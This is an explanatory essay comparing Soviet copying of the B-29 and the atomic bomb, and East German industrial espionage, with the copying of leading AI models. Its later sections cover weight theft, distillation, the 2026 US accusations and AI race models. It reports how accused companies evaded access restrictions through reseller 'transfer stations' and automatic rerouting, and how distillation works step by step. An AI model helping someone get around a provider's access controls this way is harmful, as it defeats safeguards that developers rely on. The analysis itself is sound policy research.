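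The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. That August, three Tu-4s and a passenger version flew over Moscow. Western observers hoped the three bombers were the captured B-29s, but the Americans had never lost a passenger version, so the Soviets must have built that plane themselves. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, and Soviet factories built 847. On 18 October 1951, a Tu-4 dropped the RDS-3 atomic bomb in the first Soviet airdrop test.

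### What the copy gained

Boeing took about as long to develop the B-29 as the Soviet Union took to copy it. The US Army ordered the first prototypes in the late summer of 1940, the aircraft first flew in September 1942, and it entered combat in June 1944. Both countries therefore needed about two years from order to first flight and about four from order to service. Their atomic programs also took similar lengths of time to get from first reactor to first test. Soviet industry was poorer at the start of both projects, so copying may still have saved the Soviet Union years even though it took about as long as the original work.

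Nobody knows when the "64" would have been ready, so it is hard to say how many years Tupolev saved by copying. Much of the delay to the "64" came from missing equipment. Suppliers still had to make that equipment for the copy, but each now had a working sample and a deadline that Beria enforced.

Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years. "Many" is probably too strong, since a Soviet jet bomber, the Tu-16, entered service in 1954. The Tu-4 also could not reach most of the United States and return. The magazine argues more convincingly that the project modernized the whole aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts supplier. Tupolev made use of this almost at once in the Tu-85, which flew in January 1951. It was more than 50 percent heavier than the Tu-4 and had nearly twice the range.

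Copying the R-1 took surprisingly long compared with the Tu-4. Korolev had German specialists, restored drawings and a smaller machine to copy, yet 39 months passed between the founding of Institute RABE and the first successful R-1 flight. Tupolev was probably faster because he started with a more experienced industry. The Soviet Union had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, and its factories had produced tens of thousands of aircraft during the war. Korolev's suppliers had never made a large missile, and some of the materials he needed did not exist in the country.

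### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi set out to explain why copying takes so much work even with good instructions in a 1995 study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They studied nuclear weapons and asked whether the world could ever lose the ability to make them.

Mackenzie and Spinardi contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A spy can photograph written instructions, but not tacit knowledge such as a skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child by handing over a long list of instructions.

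If explicit knowledge were enough to design a bomb, any country with the fissile material and a good description could build one fairly easily. If tacit knowledge matters, each new team has to recreate it through practice, unless its members can work beside people who already have the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason why recreating a skill should be easier than acquiring it the first time. They tested this with three kinds of evidence.

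The physicist Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy once the fissile material was available. The first staffing plan, in 1942, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the extra people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

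MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction fairly good if the measured explosive power came within 25 percent of it. A new designer with the right degree needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. Another designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

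The last kind of evidence came from other programs. Britain tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb with the help of people who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 its planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. At KB-11, Khariton asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up with many times that number. In 1948 the government also sent him an experienced mechanical engineer, General Nikolai Dukhov, as his deputy, because the scientists knew too little about production. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

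### How far the bomb evidence goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged two weaknesses in their case. The designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress judgment and experience, although colleagues who favored a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons, and a crude bomb might need much less skill.

The length of a country's program is weaker evidence than it seems of how hard a bomb is to copy. Every country that followed the United States seems to have taken longer, but each also had to produce its own fissile material, so the total time doesn't show how long the design took. Mackenzie and Spinardi told newspaper readers that the Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original took to make, and gave lack of skill as one reason. But the plutonium supply determined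 the date of the first Soviet test, so the four years are poor evidence of how hard the design was to copy.

First tests also complicate their argument. As far as they could find out, every foreign program succeeded at its first attempt. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, although its staff could read the documents from Los Alamos. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing, and the staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep before anyone from Los Alamos could photograph it. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, while the Soviet and British teams kept close to a bomb that had worked. Careful copiers seem to have made up for missing experience with more people and more checking.

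For a crash program, this means that acquiring tacit knowledge mainly takes staff and time for practice. A government with enough trained people can do part of that practice while it waits for something slower, as KB-11 did when it re-derived the stolen data. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published by the CIA, lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a bomb program needs, along with physicists and plutonium. The Soviet Union had such institutions, which many later programs lacked.

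### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, doubt that anyone could repeat the Tu-4 with a modern aircraft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that weapons have become vastly more complex, so a rising country gains less from being behind than it once did. Scholars of international relations had often assumed that such a country benefits because it can use what the leader has paid to discover.

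Their reasoning starts with the connections between parts. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. One with 1,000 parts has 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs never affect each other, but the designers have to find out which ones do. As machines grew more complex, so did the organizations that made them, and more of the necessary knowledge was held in the experience of particular companies, which an outsider does not get by stealing their files. The Gillis add in War on the Rocks that very small flaws can make a modern aircraft fail or let an enemy detect it.

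*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares Germany's effort to match British battleships before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany's first battleship comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, which had made older ones obsolete, entered service in 1909, less than three years after the British ship. China has had a much harder time, even with the help of cyberespionage, foreign suppliers and a huge industry. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22.

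The Tu-4 falls between these cases. It had 105,000 parts, and Stalin's ban on changes was a crude way to handle how they depended on each other, since an exact copy should work even if nobody understands why. This method works only if engineers can measure everything that matters. They could learn most of what matters about a B-29 by measuring and weighing its parts and analyzing the materials chemically. A modern fighter is harder to copy this way because it also depends on software and on manufacturing steps that leave little trace in the finished part.

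The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and the Gillis replied (the full exchange is in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). Two cases are a small basis for a general rule, and the stealth fighter is among the hardest things to copy. Later assessments of China are also mixed. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) repeats the Pentagon's judgment that China is at or near the frontier in numerous technologies, but lists the difficulty of copying among the limits on China's strategy. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts that Soviet theft often failed but argues that China is better placed, because its companies and universities are part of the networks that create new technology.

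The Gillis' argument is convincing about building a weapon that performs as well as the original, but it applies less to choosing what to build. Kurchatov learned from a few pages that a graphite reactor would make plutonium, and this would have been just as useful to know if the reactor had been ten times as complicated. A crash program may also accept a worse copy to get it sooner, whereas the Gillis judge a copy by whether it performs as well as the original.

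### What East German spies were worth

Case studies cannot show how much stolen technology is worth on average. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson could estimate this for East Germany because a database from the Stasi's foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) reports their final results, and their 2017 working paper describes the data and methods.

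The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants in the West sent between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which let the economists assign most items to 16 industries.

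They compared these numbers with the gap in productivity between the same industries in West and East Germany. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each industry:

change in gap over three years = a × information received + b × gap in patents + c × starting gap + industry effect + year effect

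The number of items covers the preceding three years and is measured relative to the industry's output. The value of *a* was negative, as it should be if espionage helped East Germany catch up. In the working paper, when an industry received one standard deviation more information (a typical difference between observations), its gap shrank by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) gives 7.3 points for the published version.

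If the Stasi sent informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway, this result would overstate how useful espionage was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the estimate using only differences in spying that the Stasi had probably not planned. The effect was about a third larger when they relied on informants already in place in 1970, and more than twice as large when they relied on productive informants who stopped reporting, for example because they retired. They also checked whether reports to East Berlin appeared to help 18 other countries catch up with West Germany, which would have meant the method was flawed. Only Luxembourg showed even a weak effect, and it was in the opposite direction.

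Espionage helped East German industry, but how much is less certain. In 1989 East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry. The working paper implies that the figure would have been about 33 percent without espionage. The published estimate, a ratio 13.3 percent lower, implies about 30 percent. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarizes another version, says the gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger. Because the estimate doubled between drafts, the safest conclusion is that spying helped noticeably but left most of the gap in place.

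### Who benefited, and what it displaced

Most of the gain came from the 2.8 percent of assessed information that the Stasi graded "very valuable". The economists could detect no effect from the much larger amount of average material. Items with low grades also seemed to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide. The atomic spies' files were probably just as uneven, since Fuchs's description of implosion mattered more than thousands of other pages.

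Espionage also helped most where East Germany was close behind. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, the effect was about twelve times as large as in the quarter with the widest gap, where it may have been zero. This is probably because engineers who can almost make a product themselves know how to use stolen information. Yet about two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics, where the gap was unusually wide. That gap grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and they estimate it would have reached 562 percent without the spies.

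East Germany came closest to a crash program in electronics. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, the company that had made gyroscopes for the rebuilt V-2s, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered both in 1988. The company could make samples of its own chip, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce it. OODA Loop quotes the historian Kristie Macrakis's view that copying had worked for earlier products, such as the IBM 360 computer, but "hit a wall" with advanced computing.

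The spying seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader."

Patents are an imperfect measure of research, however, because a company that improves on a stolen process has good reason not to describe it in a public application. Some of the missing patents may reflect work that was kept secret. Still, the result agrees with Macrakis's archival finding that money went into stealing technology at the expense of developing it.

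The Soviet copies displaced domestic work for a shorter time than East German espionage did. Tupolev's bureau and KB-11 were each ordered to make one copy, and then designed its successor themselves. East German companies sent the Stasi new wish lists year after year, which gave them less reason to learn to do without stolen technology.

Glitz and Meyersson's figures cannot be converted into months saved on a weapon because they measure the productivity of whole industries, where finishing one product a year early may hardly show. They are useful for studying a crash program mainly because they indicate who can use stolen information.

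### When a copier gains most

Three conditions recur in these studies and in the Soviet programs: trained people, capable suppliers and an original that somebody has already tested.

| Copy | Trained people | Suppliers | Tested original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Experienced bomber designers | Large aircraft industry, with gaps in electronics and plastics | Yes, three in flying condition | First flight after 23 months |
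| R-1 | Small Soviet teams, with German help | Few at first | Yes | First successful flight after 39 months |
| RDS-1 | Strong physicists, few production engineers | Had to be built up | Yes, but only on paper for the copiers | Test after 48 months |
| The Tube (hydrogen bomb) | Strong physicists | Never the main obstacle | No | Given up |
| One-megabit chip | Competent engineers, far behind the leaders | Weak | Yes | Samples only |

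With trained people, a copier can understand the original and change what local industry cannot reproduce. The completion date usually depends on suppliers, since the drawings are finished long before the last factory has learned to make its part. A tested original protects the copier from the worst mistake, which is to spend years on something that cannot work, as Soviet physicists did with the Tube.

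A country that meets all three conditions could often have built something similar by itself, as Tupolev was trying to do, so copying saves it some time and a good deal of risk. A country that lacks the people or the suppliers has more to learn from the original but cannot quickly put most of it to use. Copying probably saves the most time for a country in between, with good engineers, factories it can order to change, and a specific gap that the original fills.

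## What this history suggests about copying leading AI systems

The most capable AI models on sale in late 2026 come from American companies. Chinese companies have followed within months, and American officials accuse them of copying. AI policy researchers have looked at the Soviet bomb project to judge how much a rival can gain by copying.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate a reply to what a user types. Developers train the model by running trillions of words through it and gradually adjusting the weights so that it predicts the next word better. Training takes skilled people, good data and thousands of specialized chips.

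### Ideas and scale

The Soviet case suggests that theft helps most when the leader's advantage rests on a few compact ideas. Fuchs could describe implosion on paper, which spared Soviet physicists a long search. If an AI company's lead also rests on a few such ideas, one employee could give most of it away in a conversation.

Theft of ideas matters less if progress comes mainly from scale. According to the scaling hypothesis, today's methods would eventually produce AI that transforms society if developers made the models large enough. A rival who stole the methods would still need chips, electricity and money. Either way, some skill would be hard to steal, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running mostly by working with people who already know.

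Recent events suggest that ideas and scale both matter. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not disclose the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 came out 130 days after the first commercial model with an equal score, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

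The idea spread quickly, much as Soviet physicists found the key to the hydrogen bomb within weeks of the American explosion that convinced them a key existed. But DeepSeek could use the idea only because it already had a capable model and the chips to train it.

Scale also changes what is worth stealing. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of all the computing used to train it. As progress depends more on scale, stolen ideas become less valuable and stolen models become more valuable.

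### What theft does to a race

Copying might also make AI more dangerous, by pushing rivals to take less care. Two game-theory models of technology races give different answers.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first, in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much care to take, and care lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the team down. For two teams that know each other's abilities, the result simplifies to:

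leader's level of care = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Care runs from 0, which means certain disaster, to 1, which means no risk. A lead of 1 would let the leader take full care and still tie with a rival that took none. Enmity is 0 if a team would be as happy for its rival to win safely as to win itself, and 1 if it thinks a safe win by its rival would be as bad as a disaster. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the rival to overtake it by taking less care.

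Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. The leader's care is then 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If theft halves the lead, the chance rises to 80 percent. If the discovery of the theft also raises enmity to 0.8, the chance reaches about 88 percent. On this reasoning, even people who have no preference about which side wins should want to prevent espionage.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built the rival model, which combines features of an arms race and a patent race. Enmity always adds to the risk, but a smaller lead can reduce it. A hostile team that is far behind may decide it can win only by ignoring safety, while the same team close behind could take some care and still have a chance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) instead stresses the dangers the model implies when rivals are closely matched. Both readings can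 be right because the effect of the lead depends on the conditions.

The Soviet case offers some support for each model. The Soviet Union was hostile and far behind, and it exposed its plutonium workers to very high doses of radiation to save time. The United States pressed ahead with the hydrogen bomb within five months of losing its nuclear monopoly. But American leaders had not known how small their lead was, because the CIA had expected the Soviet bomb to take years longer. A lead can make a team careful only if the team knows about it, and a team that overestimates its lead may be careful because of that mistake.

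Neither model allows for the possibility that espionage can pass on knowledge that prevents accidents, as probably happened at KB-11, where stolen measurements spared the physicists a series of dangerous experiments. The models also leave out moves such as sabotage or war. They explain why enmity is dangerous, but they cannot show that a particular theft would raise the risk.

### Methods, weights and outputs

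*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) distinguishes several things a follower might take from an AI company. Toner runs a research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Methods are the closest match to what the atomic spies delivered. Toner writes that a valuable secret about training may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers take such secrets with them when they change jobs. Followers can also learn many methods from published papers. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how the company develops its technology.

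A stolen copy of a model's weights would work as well as the original from the first day, and the thief could modify it. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. A thief could copy five terabytes in about 11 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Tupolev needed 23 months to get his copy of the B-29 into the air, because factories had to reproduce every part. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and could not learn from the weights alone how its developers trained it.

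None of the thefts that Toner lists involved a leading model's weights. Apart from the OpenAI case, one theft concerned Google's AI chips, and a former employee, Linwei Ding, was found guilty of it in January 2026. The other was of four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training material to American AI companies. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. Fuchs went undetected for about four years after he handed over the bomb design.

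Some companies release "open-weight" models, publishing the weights so that any rival can have a finished model without stealing it. Other companies keep the weights private and sell access, so customers see only the model's replies. A rival can collect those replies and train its own model on them, a method called distillation.

| What a follower takes | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
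| Published or stolen methods | Choices of design and training that work | Chips, data, skilled people and time to train |
| Stolen weights | A finished model | Chips to run it, and its own research for the next one |
| A model's replies | Training examples for chosen skills | A capable model of its own, and chips to train and run it |

### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". A developer first collects questions in an area where the student is weak, such as mathematics, then sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. Next, it discards the bad replies, for instance by running code the teacher wrote to see whether it works. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining replies, adjusting the student's weights to make each reply more probable. One adjustment might raise the student's probability for the right next word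 from 10 percent to 12 percent, and the student gains the skill through a great many such adjustments.

In the original version, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers. If the teacher gives a picture a 90 percent chance of showing a dog and a 9 percent chance of showing a wolf, the student also learns that dogs look like wolves. Customers of today's large models usually receive only text, which carries less information per example.

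Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many cases of US AI models being used to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one case, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on American models' replies, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

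If each example in the Shanghai set ran to 2,000 words, the whole set came to about 21 million words, or a hundred-thousandth of a two-trillion-word training collection. So few examples cannot teach a model a language or general knowledge, but they can help a student model that already has both. Stolen papers similarly gave the most help to East German industries that were already close behind.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, design or developers' methods. It may do much worse on questions unlike those its own developer asked the teacher. It can also pick up the teacher's mistakes, as Zeldovich's team picked up Teller's. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

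### The accusations of 2026

The American government made its most detailed accusations in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had distilled American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and switching automatically to another route when one was blocked.

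Toner notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through over 24,000 accounts, to three of these companies. At 1,000 words per reply, that would be 16 billion words, which is less than one percent of a two-trillion-word collection but far more than the Shanghai set.

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They inferred this from the campaigns' size and sophistication, but effort is a poor measure of results. East Germany's spies, for example, concentrated on computers and electronics, yet the gap with West Germany in those fields kept growing.

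Some of the agencies' details are also inconsistent. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions, but not for the original R1, which made the company famous. Older evidence about the original R1 comes from Microsoft researchers, who in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.

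The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation. Beria feared that the atomic papers were this kind of trap, and a Chinese developer today has good reason to suspect the same of a model's replies. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of replies to detect such tricks. A developer can also compare several American models' answers to the same question, as Kurchatov compared Fuchs's reports with Hall's. But models trained on much the same text are more likely than two independent spies to make the same mistake.

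AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and offered to act against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied similar accusations, according to TechRadar. The technique is indeed common. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' replies to build competitors.

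Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model mainly to its own innovations. After Anthropic strengthened its defenses, Chinese companies went about two months without a major release, and many people took this as proof that they depended on distillation. Moonshot released the stronger K3.1 Pro on 24 October, which 佘 considers a clear counterexample.

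It counts against the claim that Chinese progress rests entirely on distillation. But Moonshot could have used replies it had collected earlier, or found a way around the defenses, so distillation may still have helped a great deal. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled examples, which only the Chinese companies could do. Until somebody publishes such a test, Toner's cautious view is easier to defend than the agencies'.

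### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually estimate the gap from open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the best ones are Chinese. Raschka takes a model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looks up when a commercial American model first reached that score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

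The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its own general index in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the average at four months for early 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months for two slightly older models, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

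The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is about twice as long on those with private questions as on those with public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figures are probably closer to the true lag.

| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
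| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General index, average (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

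None of these figures explains why the followers are as close as they are. Amazon is an American company that the agencies did not accuse of anything, yet its model is further behind than Moonshot's. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, before the campaigns the agencies describe, so short lags are possible without illicit copying.

A lag also changes for reasons unrelated to the follower. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. Raschka notes that leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

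The Soviet weapons programs show that the length of a lag can be a misleading guide to how much copying helped. The Soviet Union was further behind the United States with the atomic bomb, for which it had an excellent stolen design, than with the two-stage hydrogen bomb, for which it had a bad one. Measuring the contribution of copying requires an estimate of how long the lag would have been without it, which is as hard to make for AI as it has been for the atomic bomb.

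### Chips and uranium ore

The Soviet bomb was delayed by a shortage of uranium, which stolen documents could not supply. Advanced chips are a similar constraint in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

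So the United States has received about seven times as much as China. Groves's attempt to corner uranium worked much less well, because the Soviet army had occupied countries that had ore. Controls on chips have better prospects in this respect, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips has to learn to make them, which takes machines and tacit knowledge that very few companies have.

In other respects their prospects are worse. F-1 would not have run with half its uranium, but a developer with half as many chips can train a smaller model or take longer. Developers also keep finding ways to train a model with less computing power, while Kurchatov could not change how much uranium a graphite reactor needs. And a company can rent chips in another country over the internet.

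Hatz describes two more limits, from a study of computing controls by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Chips are not radioactive, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material. Once someone releases a model's weights, others can use the model without the chips that trained it, which has no real parallel in the nuclear case.

Distillation makes the comparison weaker still. An American company uses a great deal of computing power to train a model and a little more to produce each reply. A follower who collects the replies gets some benefit from that computing without owning the chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Fuchs's reports could not supplement Kurchatov's uranium supply in a similar way. Distillation can reduce the advantage that chips give the United States, although followers still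 need chips of their own.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that a nuclear weapon has a narrow military use, while businesses and individuals use AI for all kinds of work. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the dangers.

Some of these differences affect what the Soviet case can show. A bomb program ends with a test, so historians can ask how many months a stolen document saved. AI development has no such endpoint, and a follower who catches up on one skill may still be far behind on another. Unlike Los Alamos, AI companies also have customers. They earn money by selling their models' replies, so they cannot stop distillation simply by keeping those replies secret.

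Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and more easily discuss ambitious proposals such as international control. These uses are reasonable and don't depend on measurement. But predicting how many months copying will save an AI company requires the two cases to be alike, and a single historical case is a poor basis for such a prediction.

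In one of the works that Hatz reviewed, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that developers should not postpone safety research in the expectation that a long lead will give them time for it just before they achieve very powerful AI.

The Soviet case supports Ord's claim about leaks, since Moscow had a description of the implosion bomb before the Americans tested it. It gives less support to his claim about how close rivals would stay, because the Soviet Union then needed four years to build its own bomb. But the AI lags measured in 2026 range from three to ten months. If those measurements are even roughly right, a leading AI company would have a much shorter lead than the United States had after 1945, and therefore less time for safety research.
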